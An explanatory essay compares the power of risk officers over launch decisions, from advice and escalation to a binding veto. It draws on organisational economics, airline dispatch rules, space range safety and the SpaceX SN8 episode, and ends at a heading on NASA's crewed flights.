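# Binding veto or right to escalate: what power a risk officer should have over a product launch

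## Veto, escalation and override in a launch decision

Organisations whose products or operations can harm outsiders often employ someone to judge that risk, and they must decide what this person may do when colleagues want to go ahead anyway. A *launch decision* is the decision to release a product, start a flight or begin an activity that exposes others to risk. A *risk officer* is anyone, whatever their title, who judges the risk of a launch as their job and does not run the product or operation. Some organisations give the officer a *binding veto*, which means the officer can stop a launch and law or contract bars anyone inside the organisation from overriding that decision. Others grant an *escalation-only right*, which lets the officer object and take the objection to a higher decision-maker, who may launch anyway.

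Suppose a company plans to release an AI model on Monday. The product head has good test results and customers waiting. The risk officer has read the same results, noticed that the testers never tried one kind of misuse, and wants two more weeks. If the officer has a binding veto, they can stop the Monday launch. The product head can then run the missing test or change the product, but the chief executive can keep the Monday date only by replacing the officer. If the officer has only a right to escalate, they can report the gap in writing to the chief executive, or go past the chief executive to the board, but whoever makes the final decision can still launch on Monday.

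Either colleague may be wrong about the missing test. A *wrongful launch* is the release of a product the company should have stopped, and a *wrongful hold* is the stopping of one it should have released. Wrongful holds are easier to overlook because a delay rarely has an identifiable victim. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, built a theory of organisational reliability that counts both errors (type I and type II in statistics) and used it to ask how far NASA's structure contributed to the loss of the space shuttle. An officer who can block launches will stop some bad ones and some good ones, in proportions that depend on how often each approver errs and whether they err on the same launches.

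### From advice to veto

Some other powers are weaker than both of these, and others fall between them. They are listed below in rough order of how hard they make it to launch over the officer's objection.

| Power | What the officer may do | Who can launch anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion | The product head |
| Escalation-only right | Object, and take the objection to a higher decision-maker | The higher decision-maker |
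| Hold | Stop the launch until someone meets a named condition or a higher body decides | The higher body, once it has decided |
| Joint sign-off | Withhold one of the two approvals that the launch needs | Nobody, unless the rule provides a tie-breaker |
| Binding veto | Stop the launch | Nobody inside the organisation |

A right to escalate differs from a power to hold a launch mostly in timing. If the chief executive is on a plane all Sunday before a Monday morning launch, an officer who can only escalate will probably fail to stop it, while an officer with a hold can delay it until the chief executive lands.

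Joint sign-off is harder to classify. Either signatory can stop the launch, so the officer has no special standing. Signing also makes the officer an approver who shares responsibility if things go wrong, whereas a veto holder who stays silent has arguably approved nothing. If a board can settle a disagreement between the two, the arrangement is closer to a hold, but if nobody can, each signatory in effect has a binding veto.

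An *override clause* is a written rule for who may launch a product despite the risk officer's objection, and on what conditions. Any power short of a binding veto can be overridden, even without such a clause. Small differences in wording can make the officer's power stronger or weaker.

An officer who is said to hold a "veto" may have only a right to escalate. The consulting firm Bain promotes a scheme called RAPID, which divides a decision among people who recommend, agree, perform, give input and decide. Safety and risk staff often have the "agree" role. Bain's brief on the scheme states that they hold no veto. The recommender must try to satisfy them and, if that fails, must report their dissent to the one person who decides. An earlier Bain article, Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko's *Who has the "D"?*, calls the same power a veto but requires anyone who uses it to offer an alternative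 or escalate the issue to the decider. Both texts describe only a right to escalate, with a duty to negotiate first.

Bain recommends a single decider because two people who both think they have the final say will fight over the decision, and decisions stall when nobody has it. This is a fair objection to binding vetoes in ordinary business, but Bain supports it only with anecdotes, mostly about companies that lost time or money through a bad decision. Bain also advises lighter consultation for decisions that a company can easily undo. A launch that nobody can recall is the opposite case, and a stalled decision may well do less harm there than a bad launch.

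### The three lines

Many companies use the *three lines* model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors restated in 2020, to decide where the risk officer belongs. The first line is the business units, which deliver the products and manage their risks. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which supply expertise to the first line, monitor it and challenge it. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and is accountable to the board, independently of management. For an AI company, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests the research team as the first line, a risk team under a chief risk officer as the second, and internal audit as the third. It also suggests that the second line report to the board or its risk committee.

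A binding veto doesn't fit this model well. The IIA leaves responsibility for managing risk with the first line and describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", even where the chief risk officer reports directly to the board. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, counts a company's legal team as second line only if it has no decision power and merely supports the first line. On that reading, a chief risk officer with a binding veto is no longer only checking the first line's decisions but also helping to make them.

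That alone is a weak reason against doing so, because nobody has shown that the standard model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, although in a 2015 survey of internal auditors across 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. He also cites earlier critics who complain that second-line staff are too close to the people who make the profits, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show.

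### Formal and real authority

The power that the rules give a risk officer may differ greatly from what the officer can actually bring about. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, introduced the standard terms for this difference. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision, which someone else may hold. Aghion and Tirole attribute the difference to information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but a superior who knows much less about the matter, and whose aims do not conflict too much with the subordinate's, does better to accept the proposal than to choose blindly.

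Their model has a superior and a subordinate looking over several possible projects. The superior's effort gives her a probability E of learning what each project is worth; the subordinate's effort gives him a probability e. If she knows, she picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only he knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, since on average it is worth αB to her, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how closely their interests match. If neither knows, they do nothing. With g(E) as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

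E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term, (1 − E)·e, is the probability that the subordinate gets his way, where E is the probability that his superior learns the facts and e is the probability that he does. If she learns them 20% of the time and he learns them 90% of the time, he settles 72% of the decisions, even though he has no formal right to settle any.

A risk officer whose advice the chief executive always follows has more power than one who holds a veto but never dares to use it. Suppose the officer at one company may only escalate, but the chief executive, who has no time to read test reports, has accepted every objection so far. At a second company, the officer holds a binding veto, but the chief executive sets the officer's pay, and the last officer to refuse a launch was gone within a month. Product heads at the first company will rework a plan as soon as the officer expresses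 doubts, while those at the second can ignore such doubts. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) draws a similar distinction at OpenAI between having the legal right to intervene and actually intervening.

In this theory, chief executives defer to whoever knows more and seems to want roughly what they want, and on the eve of a launch that may be the product head rather than the risk officer. If the complaint that second-line staff see only what the business units show them is right, the officer has little private knowledge with which to influence the decision. A formal right is especially useful to an officer in this position. Aghion and Tirole note that even an ignorant superior can extract information by withholding approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful option, provided she can verify that evidence. An officer with a veto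 can likewise withhold approval until the product head supplies a missing test, while an adviser can only ask for it.

The right to decide also affects how hard people work and how much they tell each other. Let b be the value to the subordinate of his own favourite project, β the fraction of b he can expect when the superior's favourite goes ahead instead, and E the probability that the superior learns the facts. While she can overrule him, his marginal gain from a better chance of learning the facts himself is (1 − E)b. If he has the right to decide, the gain is (1 − βE)b, which is larger whenever β is below 1, so he investigates more. The superior loses control, however, and investigates less herself. For launches, this favours the veto, since an officer whose findings the chief executive can dismiss has less reason to look for them.

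A veto can also discourage candour. In the model, a subordinate withholds what he knows if β is smaller than e, meaning that he expects to lose more than he gains from a well-informed superior. A product team has the same motive to say little when it faces an officer who has a veto and shares few of its aims. The motive weakens when the two sides want similar things, and subordination can then even encourage people to talk. Whether candour is a reason for a veto therefore depends on how closely the officer's aims match the product team's.

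Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a project loses its value, the less carefully a superior checks it and the more likely she is to approve it. A fixed Monday deadline therefore shifts real authority towards whoever brings a finished proposal.

They also describe an arrangement between full delegation and none, which they call contingent delegation. The superior can take the decision back, but doing so has a drawback for her. If that drawback outweighs what she would gain from a minor reversal but not from a major one, she will overrule only in major cases. A chief executive who must give the board written reasons before launching over an objection faces such a drawback, and may override only when the launch seems worth it.

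If managers can overrule the risk officer without consequence, a right only to escalate can decay into *routine overruling*, in which managers set objections aside so often that the objections no longer affect decisions. Aghion and Tirole propose counting overrides as one measure of real authority, but warn that people censor themselves when they know they will lose. A company with no recorded overrides may therefore have an officer whom everyone heeds, or one who has stopped objecting.

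### What the officer may refuse, and for how many launches

Two vetoes with equal legal force can allow different grounds for stopping a launch. A veto based on pre-set criteria applies when, for example, a model scores above a fixed limit on a test of dangerous skills, and any dispute is then about whether the testers measured properly. A veto based on judgement lets the officer stop a launch because the evidence looks thin. In the Monday example, an officer who can enforce only criteria could not stop the release over a misuse that nobody had thought of, unless the criteria happened to require that particular test. An officer free to use judgement could stop it, but would have little to cite when the chief executive asked why, and product teams cannot design to an unwritten standard.

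People with sign-off power also tend to judge more than they were asked to. Bain describes a medical device company whose regulatory staff had to sign off marketing brochures and in time were ruling on the colours. The company then limited them to checking whether the text complied with federal regulations.

Criteria shift power to whoever writes them, and that power can be greater than a veto over any single launch. In another of Bain's examples, a retail bank required approval from its finance and risk staff for every direct-mail campaign, even exact repeats. It then issued guidelines within which marketing managers could decide for themselves. Only new offers and mailings to new populations still needed approval. Whoever writes such guidelines shapes every campaign without having to refuse a colleague in person. Guidelines suit launches that resemble earlier ones, but somebody still has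 to judge the first launch of a new kind.

### Four questions for each case

Comparing an airline with a bank or an AI developer means asking the same four questions of each.

1. **Who can say no, and on what grounds?** The answer covers the person, the rung on the scale and the choice between criteria and judgement. It may include people outside the organisation, such as a regulator.

2. **Who can overturn the no?** Besides the person named in an override clause, this takes in anyone who can reach the same result indirectly, by dismissing the officer, rewriting the criteria or sending the launch to a different approver.

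3. **What happens if nobody decides?** The officer may be ill, or the board may not meet until Thursday. Either the launch waits or it goes ahead, and the side that the default favours has less need to persuade anyone.

4. **Who learns of the disagreement, and who answers for the result afterwards?** Aghion and Tirole report a view among legal specialists that liability should track real authority, so that directors who oversee only a few activities bear more of it than directors who oversee many. Applied to launches, the view would spare an officer who never had a chance of stopping one. It would also go easier on an executive who approves too many launches to read about any of them, and that is an awkward thing to reward. A dated record of who received the objection would make the excuse harder to use.

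## Airline dispatchers and captains

A scheduled airline flight in the United States can't leave until the captain, whom the regulations call the pilot in command, and the *aircraft dispatcher* agree that it is safe. The dispatcher works in the airline's operations centre, plans the route and fuel, watches the weather and follows the flight until it lands. Either the captain or the dispatcher can keep the aircraft on the ground, but the captain makes the final decision in the air. The industry calls this *joint operational control*. A dispatcher only partly fits the definition of a risk officer, because dispatchers also plan the flights whose risk they judge.

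### Origins in the 1930s

In May 1935 a TWA airliner bound for Kansas City crashed in fog near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five people, including US Senator Bronson Cutting. The pilot had flown on from Albuquerque with a faulty radio and found the weather at Kansas City too poor to land. Federal investigators faulted both the pilot, for continuing without a working radio, and the company's ground staff, for not sending him somewhere with better weather while he still had the fuel.

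A Senate committee investigated the case and criticized the regulator. Three years later Congress passed the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which listed dispatchers among the "airmen" whom a new federal authority could certify. Cutting's death was one cause of the Act, along with other crashes and a long quarrel over who should regulate airlines.

### From planning to an emergency

Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations gives the captain and dispatcher joint control over domestic flights and "flag" flights, which are mostly scheduled international ones. Regulators last amended its central sections in 1996. *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, in the eCFR text in force in July 2026, makes the two jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight.

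During planning, the dispatcher must be thoroughly familiar with the weather on the route and give the captain all available weather reports and forecasts. Many of the limits in the eCFR's *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* are numerical. A domestic airliner normally needs enough fuel to reach its destination, fly on to the most distant alternate airport in its plan, and stay in the air for another 45 minutes. A domestic flight on instruments must have an alternate unless forecasts show a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles from an hour before arrival to an hour after. A dispatcher can still use their own judgement to refuse a flight that meets every limit.

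The two then sign a *dispatch release*, the document that authorises the flight. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch. Under a separate section, no one may start a flight without a dispatcher's specific authorisation, except after a short stop on the way.

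"No person" includes the chief executive as well as the captain. The rules contain no tie-breaker, so the captain and the dispatcher each hold what amounts to a binding veto before departure. An airline that still wants the flight to go might look for another dispatcher, which these sections do not expressly forbid. But that dispatcher would also have to believe the flight is safe, and would be personally responsible for releasing it.

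The dispatcher must cancel or replan a flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't operate safely as planned. This rule delays or cancels some flights that would have been safe, in order to prevent unsafe departures, and if nobody decides, the aircraft stays at the gate.

Once flight time begins, the regulations give the captain "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft". Flight time starts when the aircraft first moves under its own power in order to fly, so the captain has this authority before takeoff. The dispatcher must still cancel or redispatch the flight if it is unsafe.

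Changing destination in the air requires an amended release, a record of the amendment, and a new airport that meets the dispatching requirements. If either the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight can't be completed safely, the captain may not legally continue towards the airport unless the captain believes there is no safer procedure. Continuing then counts as an emergency. In effect, the captain can override the dispatcher, but only on grounds of safety. A captain who is still taxiing could rarely rely on this exception, because stopping is nearly always safer.

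In an emergency that needs an immediate decision, the captain may depart from any rule as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency in flight must tell the captain, find out the captain's decision and have it recorded. The dispatcher may declare an emergency and act alone only when unable to reach the captain. The Federal Aviation Administration (2010) confirmed in a legal interpretation that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's decision.

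Whoever declares the emergency must report any deviation from the rules to the FAA in writing, and a captain must do so within ten days of returning home. Overruling a dispatcher in flight can therefore bring paperwork and the regulator's attention. In Aghion and Tirole's model, drawbacks of this kind lead superiors to reverse decisions only in cases that matter.

The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* is a more general rule that makes the pilot "the final authority" on operating any aircraft. The FAA wrote in the same letter that Part 121's specific provisions apply to airline flights instead, so a captain presumably can't cite the general rule to leave without a release.

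It makes practical sense to give the captain the final say after takeoff. A flight can wait out a storm on the ground at little risk, but once in the air it has to land before its fuel runs out. The captain can also see the cloud ahead when the dispatcher may be out of contact.

### Charter flights and Europe

US charter flights and many cargo flights belong to a separate class called *supplemental operations*. On these flights, the captain shares responsibility with the airline's director of operations, who may delegate the work but not the responsibility. The release needs only one signature, but a captain may sign it only if both the captain and the person the operator has authorised believe the flight is safe.

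This second opinion is less independent than a dispatcher's because it comes from the person who runs the operation or that person's delegate. Neither needs a dispatcher's certificate. The director is still responsible for diverting an unsafe flight. But the rule that forbids a captain to continue in unsafe conditions depends only on the captain's opinion here, while on scheduled flights the dispatcher's opinion also counts.

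European Union law gives dispatchers even less authority. Regulation 965/2012 requires an airline to have a system of operational control but doesn't require a licensed dispatcher to run it. A flight may not begin until its commander is satisfied that it meets a list of conditions. Many European airlines employ dispatchers, but their power to stop a flight comes from the company's operations manual, which the company can rewrite within limits its regulator accepts. Major airlines on both sides of the Atlantic have very good safety records, so an airline can be safe without giving dispatchers a legal veto. It is hard to tell how much the veto adds, because the two systems share many other safeguards.

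### What protects the dispatcher, and what wears the protection down

A US dispatcher's best protection is a personal federal certificate. The U.S. Code's *Aircraft dispatching* section bars anyone from working as an airline dispatcher without one. Because the FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate for a violation, a manager who presses a dispatcher to sign an unlawful release is asking them to risk their livelihood. A captain who departs without a release also risks losing their licence.

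The airline employs both the dispatcher and the captain, but a union contract makes it harder to punish an individual dispatcher through pay. In October 2026, nearly 600 dispatchers and operations specialists at American Airlines approved a new five-year contract (Vasile, 2026, *American Dispatchers, Operations Specialists Approve New Contract*). Not every airline has such a contract. Dispatchers at the regional carrier SkyWest had no union in 2022 (The Seattle Times, *While you're in the air, pilots' key partners may be working*).

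People on the ground can also put commercial pressure on pilots. After Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. The FAA's *AC 120 101 CHG 1*, a guidance circular on operational control, repeats the recommendation. Under such pressure, the captain has to resist the people who are supposed to provide the second check.

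Workload is a less obvious problem, because a dispatcher is responsible for many flights and a captain for only one. In 2022 the Transport Workers Union estimated that about eight Republic Airways dispatchers were working from home on a typical day and managing about 150 flights, or roughly 19 each. The union was campaigning against remote dispatching, which the FAA had allowed during the pandemic. Republic and SkyWest said that safety remained a priority.

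HS Today's *Security and Safety Concerns Over Airline Dispatchers Working from Home* quotes a letter to the FAA in which two House committee chairs listed failures of remote dispatching. A Republic pilot who was circling because of weather and preparing to divert couldn't reach a remote dispatcher for about 30 minutes. Another dispatcher stayed on duty for more than 12 hours, over the 10-hour limit, because the colleague due to take over from home had lost access to the system. A dispatcher's veto is of little use if the dispatcher is exhausted or offline. The TWU union credits the 2024 FAA reauthorisation law with ending remote dispatching, and the U.S. Code now requires airlines to maintain enough dispatch centres to control every flight at all times.

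A veto is easier to remove when it rests on a company's promise rather than on regulation. NetJets, which flies business jets under different rules from the scheduled airlines, used to state on its website that no flight left without the approval of both its pilots and its certified dispatchers. The dispatchers' union, Teamsters Local 284, alleged in *NetJets Reduces Safety Role of FAA-Licenses Dispatchers in Flight Operations* (2024) that a new automated system would release some flights before any dispatcher had looked at them. It called this a breach of its labour contract and filed a grievance. The union expected NetJets to reply that the system met minimum standards, and in doing so to concede that its promise had gone further than the law. A scheduled airline couldn't make the same change unless the regulations changed.

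### American Airlines Flight 1420

Even a rested dispatcher with full legal protection may agree with a bad plan. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420* (2001) describes such a case from the night of 1 June 1999.

Bad weather had delayed the aircraft meant for the flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Little Rock. The first officer warned gate agents that the flight had to leave by 11.16 pm because of the crew's duty-time limit, and suggested that the dispatcher find another aircraft or cancel. The airline found an aircraft, and the flight left at about 10.40 pm, more than two hours late, with 145 people aboard.

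About 14 minutes later the dispatcher messaged the crew that the weather around Little Rock might be a factor on arrival. He suggested that they hurry, if possible, to beat the thunderstorms, and they acknowledged the message. The flight's paperwork listed Nashville and Dallas/Fort Worth as alternates, but the first officer later told investigators that there had been no discussion of delaying the landing or diverting.

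At 11.25 pm the captain said they had to "get over there quick". The controller at Little Rock issued two warnings of windshear, an abrupt change of wind over a short distance, and reported falling visibility on the runway. The crew continued even though the crosswind exceeded the company's limit. The aircraft touched down at 11.50 pm, ran off the end of the runway and broke through part of the approach lighting. Eleven people died, including the captain.

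The dispatcher and the captain both accepted the plan to arrive before the storm that night, and neither overruled the other. The dispatcher could have refused the release, or told the crew in flight that they couldn't land safely, which would have obliged the captain to turn away or treat the flight as an emergency. The captain could have diverted at any time. The dispatcher's job included questioning the plan, but he had suggested that the crew hurry.

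The rules make it likely that the captain and dispatcher will make the same mistakes, because the captain gets much of the weather information from the dispatcher. The two also worked for the same airline and were trying to complete the same late flight. Two approvers who are wrong for the same reason stop fewer bad flights than two whose mistakes are unrelated.

The decision to fly only partly explains the deaths. Spoilers are wing panels that rise after touchdown to put weight on the wheels, and the crew had neither armed them nor raised them by hand. The NTSB concluded that this was the most important reason the aircraft couldn't stop on the runway. American Airlines, which had an interest in drawing attention to the landing, stressed that conclusion in its response to the investigation. With the spoilers up, the flight might have arrived late but safely, and few people would have asked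 about the dispatcher's message.

Software could be another source of shared error for captains and dispatchers. Since 2021, Alaska Airlines, which operates about 1,500 flights a day, has used a program called Flyways AI that combines traffic, wind and weather data and suggests routes. A manager at the airline stressed in Hawaii Public Radio's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that the program doesn't decide the route. Alaska credits it with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. Its maker also works with Delta and United, and the FAA has awarded the company an $875 million contract to modernise the management of US airspace. The dispatcher can still legally refuse a flight, but if the program gets a storm wrong, the dispatcher's plan and the captain's briefing may both contain the same error, and perhaps the FAA's picture of the traffic may too.

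## Range safety officers and go/no-go polls in space launches

Rocket launches divide responsibility more sharply than airline flights do, through two procedures that people often confuse. In a *go/no-go poll*, a member of the launch team calls in turn on the engineers who watch the engines, propellant or payload. Each engineer compares their readings with the *launch commit criteria*, the written conditions for liftoff, and answers "go" or "no go". The launch director then decides whether to launch. *Range safety* means protecting people from the rocket. A range is a launch site plus its tracking equipment and the area its rockets fly over. Its safety officers report to the range commander, not the launch director, and can hold the countdown or destroy the rocket in flight.

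The launch director and the range officer can disagree even when the rocket is healthy. If a fishing boat strays into the danger area, every engineer in the poll may say "go" while the range keeps the rocket on the pad. After liftoff, a rocket heading for a useless orbit over empty ocean is a failed mission for the launch director, but the range officer may have no reason to destroy it.

### The safety official inside the company

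Commercial launches in the United States need a licence from the FAA under Part 450 of the federal aviation regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *System safety program* section makes every licensed operator designate a *mission director*, who gives final approval to proceed, and a *safety official*. The safety official has direct access to the mission director, may examine all of the operator's safety work, and independently monitors whether colleagues follow the rules. (NASA has separate rules for dissent on its crewed flights.)

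The section gives the safety official a right to escalate but no power to stop the launch. The mission director must ensure that all of the official's concerns "are addressed", but a director who listens to a concern, writes down why it is mistaken and launches has arguably met that duty. An earlier rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006) required the launch director to see that concerns were addressed "prior to launch", and Part 450 omits those three words. The change may mean little, since addressing a launch concern after the launch would usually be pointless, but the old text gave an official firmer grounds to insist on an answer before liftoff. Both rules were in effect for five years, until the FAA (2026) moved all licensing to Part 450 in March 2026.

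Written criteria constrain the mission director more than the safety official does. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires an operator to verify that each flight commit criterion is met before the flight starts. An engineer who reports an unmet criterion therefore has something close to a veto, but only on matters the criteria cover.

### Through a countdown

The US Space Force has two national ranges, in Florida and California. An instruction from Space Systems Command (2022), which is responsible for both, treats government launches differently from FAA-licensed commercial launches.

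| Point in the countdown | Who can stop the launch | Who can release the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals before launch day | Range safety office (government) or FAA (commercial) | The same body, or whoever may grant a waiver |
| Poll | An engineer reporting an unmet criterion, or the launch director | The launch director, once the team meets the criterion or obtains a waiver |
| Range hold | Mission flight control officer or another range representative | The range, once the problem is gone; on government launches the commander can waive the requirement |
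| FAA suspension (commercial) | FAA | FAA |
| Flight | Flight control officer or onboard computer | Nobody |

The range's safety office starts drafting its own criteria long before launch day, and the range commander approves them. They cover lightning, wind, toxic fumes, blast, ships and aircraft in the danger area, and possible collisions in orbit. For a government launch, the office must also approve the flight plan, the ground safety documents and the system for destroying the rocket. A launch without these approvals can lose its place on the schedule.

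On launch day, the poll checks that the criteria still hold. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations required operators to poll, by position, the people overseeing safety-critical systems. Part 450's section on pre-flight procedures doesn't mention a poll, but an operator's licence can still require one. In June 2023 SpaceX skipped a poll due two hours before a launch from Florida and used a new control room, although the FAA had not yet approved either change. The agency sought $350,000 for the two violations, according to Space Explored's *SpaceX claims the FAA did not stop it from breaking regulations* (2024).

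Anyone who finds a problem after the poll can ask for a hold. In March 2024, a United Launch Alliance team was coming out of the last planned hold before a Delta IV Heavy launch, with four minutes left in the countdown, when someone called another hold. A pump had failed on the pipeline that supplied the rocket with nitrogen gas. The team called off that day's launch attempt and prepared to unload the propellant, SatNews (2024) reported.

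That hold concerned the launch team's own equipment. On the range's side, the *mission flight control officer* may call a hold when tracking or command equipment falls short of the criteria. The officer can also decide during the countdown that equipment listed as optional has become mandatory, which leaves some room for judgement. The range must have a way to interrupt the firing sequence, which may be a *holdfire* switch in the range control centre or just a voice link that relies on the launch team to act on the call.

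After a hold, the team may *recycle* (set the clock back and repeat the steps from there) or scrub the launch for the day. Part 450 requires procedures for returning the rocket to a safe state after a delay. The older rules also required operators to identify each condition that had to exist before another attempt, a sensible precaution because the team may be tired and eager to try again. If a rocket fails to ignite, the range assumes for 30 minutes that it could still go off, unless someone establishes sooner that it won't.

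A waiver can also end a hold. On a government launch, the range commander or a delegate can waive even a mandatory safety requirement, and the range must keep a written record. The flight control officer answers to that commander, so before liftoff the officer can hold the launch but has no binding veto. On a commercial launch, the range tells the operator "red" or "green", and the FAA must approve any departure from its safety rules. SpaceX describes waivers to its own customers as "a last resort".

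Range approval doesn't replace FAA approval. In July 2023 SpaceX launched a Falcon Heavy using a new fuel farm that range officials had approved. The FAA's waiver for the farm covered only a mission in August, Space Explored reported, and the agency treated the July launch as another violation. The FAA can also suspend a licensed launch immediately if it finds a danger to public health, property or national security.

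### Replacing the officer's judgement with software

After liftoff, there is no time to escalate a decision. In the older arrangement, the flight control officer watches a display of where the rocket would come down if its flight ended at that moment. If that point crosses a line that protects people on the ground, the officer can send a radio command to destroy the rocket.

Space Systems Command instructs the range safety officer to weigh live events, the data and the written mission rules, and to use "sound judgment". The rules should cover three situations: confirmed data show that the rocket has broken a safety limit; the rocket has broken no limit but is flying so erratically that the officer thinks it too dangerous to continue; or the officer no longer knows how the rocket is performing while it could still break a limit.

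With an *autonomous flight safety system*, a computer on the rocket decides whether to end the flight. For government launches, the range safety office supplies data files with the mission rules and the criteria for ending the flight. A line on a map is easy to program, but erratic flight is harder because engineers must decide beforehand how much deviation is too much.

The main technical advantage of an autonomous system is that the rocket no longer depends on a command from the ground to destroy itself. A range that sends destruct commands needs at least two independent chains of tracking equipment, with 99.9% reliability between them, and uninterrupted command of the rocket. With an autonomous system, the range still needs to track the rocket, but mainly to stay informed and direct an emergency response. Automation also removes the risk that an officer will hesitate to destroy a rocket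 that took years to build, or be persuaded to wait. People still argue about where to set the limits, but they do it before launch, when they have time to check the figures.

The drawback is that the computer can respond only to what its sensors measure and its programmers foresaw, whereas an officer might notice something odd on a camera or distrust a reading that made no sense. A mistake in the data files could destroy a good rocket or fail to destroy a dangerous one, and perhaps nobody could correct it in time. Responsibility also shifts from the officer to the people who wrote and approved the files, possibly months earlier. After a bad decision, investigators have to question them instead of asking an officer what they saw and why they acted.

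On commercial launches, federal rules restrict what limits those people may set. The FAA accepts three ways of protecting the public against an accident with many casualties: the ability to abort the flight, proof that expected casualties would be low without that ability, or a sufficiently reliable vehicle. Operators that rely on flight abort must set limits that keep *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of casualties if a given failure happens, at or below 0.01 when a rocket goes off course. That is an average of one casualty per hundred such failures.

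The FAA is now revising these rules. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Secretary of Transportation to reconsider Part 450, and on 9 November 2026 the agency published three proposals. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), one would let operators switch off the ability to abort during one phase of a flight and switch it back on for a later phase. The existing rule lets them switch it off only when the conditions for doing so hold for the rest of the flight.

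Another proposal concerns how operators calculate the expected casualties that are subject to the 0.01 limit. Some had calculated one figure for flights that the safety system aborts and another for flights that stray outside the limits of a useful mission. The FAA wants a single average for each type of failure in each significant period of flight, and calls this a clarification. Suppose that 90% of the flights with a certain failure end in an abort, with 0.001 expected casualties, and the other 10% have 0.05 expected casualties. If the average weights each outcome by its probability, it is 0.0059, which is within the limit, although the 0.05 figure alone would exceed it. The proposals are open for comment until 9 December and are not in force.

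### Starship SN8

In December 2020 SpaceX was preparing to test SN8, an uncrewed prototype of its Starship rocket, at its own launch site in Boca Chica, Texas, where no Space Force range commander controlled the countdown. SpaceX asked the FAA for a waiver to exceed the maximum risk to the public that federal rules allowed, and the FAA refused. SpaceX launched anyway on 9 December (Levin and Bachman, 2021, *SpaceX lacked FAA approval for launch that ended in fireball*).

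The dispute was about what would happen if the rocket exploded. Documents that Futurism described show that certain weather could strengthen the shock wave and endanger nearby homes. An FAA inspector warned SpaceX to abort the launch, according to AVweb's *FAA Defends SpaceX To Congress*. Advanced Television's *SpaceX gets FAA warning* reports that SpaceX heeded the agency's warnings for about an hour, while the two sides talked by telephone, and then launched. The rocket flew most of its planned test and blew up on landing.

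SpaceX staff said they had believed the risk was low enough to comply. The company complained that the FAA's software was a "source of frustration", sometimes inaccurate and sometimes too conservative. Wayne Monteith, who ran the FAA's space office, replied in a letter to SpaceX's president that the company's own methods "appeared to be hastily developed to meet a launch window". He also called the violation "inconsistent with a strong safety culture" in the letter, which The Independent quoted.

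SpaceX may have been right about the software. The flight can't show whether it was, because a launch can exceed the legal risk limit many times over and still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. But if the weather made the blast dangerous, a mistaken hold would probably have delayed the launch only until the weather improved. And even if the FAA's model was wrong, the agency's refusal was legally binding, and nobody at SpaceX had the right to override it with their own calculation.

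Spaceflight Now's *FAA approves Starship test after saying SpaceX violated safety rules* noted that neither SpaceX nor the FAA told the public in December that SpaceX had flown without approval. The FAA disclosed it on 2 February 2021 and licensed the next flight that same day, less than eight weeks after SN8. It had already opened an investigation, which delayed tests of the next prototype, according to SpaceNews. The FAA made SpaceX review its safety processes and required an inspector at the site for future launches. Monteith later told Congress that he would not have cleared SpaceX to fly again unless he was confident that it had fixed its procedures and safety culture.

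The FAA's main leverage over SpaceX was that the company would need permission for its next launch. That threat matters to a company with a series of prototypes to test, but it works only as a deterrent, and a delay of a few weeks is a fairly weak one. At a range with a holdfire switch, an officer could have stopped the countdown while the argument continued. The new requirement for an inspector on site doesn't provide that power. An inspector had already warned SpaceX before SN8 flew, and the company still controlled the countdown.

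SpaceX has since obtained a waiver lawfully. In 2024 the FAA published a notice of waiver for near-orbital Starship flights, concerning a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, or one per 10,000 launches. The agency that made the rule overrode it, and there is a public record of who allowed what.

The FAA's independence in such decisions is open to question, because it must promote the commercial space industry as well as regulate it. ProPublica found that this dual role put the agency under pressure during the Starship launches of 2025, and quoted a critic who called it "a direct conflict of interest". Kelvin Coleman, who headed the FAA's space office at the time, said the risk from that year's accidents had stayed within the agency's limits. The FAA's workload is also growing. The White House wants at least 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, up from 178 in 2025, according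 to CNA's *US proposes space launch rule changes in potential boost for SpaceX*. Six modifications to a single licence recently took the FAA 10,747 hours. The agency plans to hire more engineers, but on Aghion and Tirole's account, an overloaded superior will accept more proposals without learning the facts.

Operators can also benefit when the regulator rewrites the criterion. In October 2026 the FAA proposed that analyses of distant blast effects, the kind of risk at issue with SN8, should count only places where people could actually be, whereas operators currently have to consider hypothetical locations too. The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026) cited a report that the change amounts to deleting the word "hypothetical".

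## NASA's crewed flights: from Challenger to formal dissent

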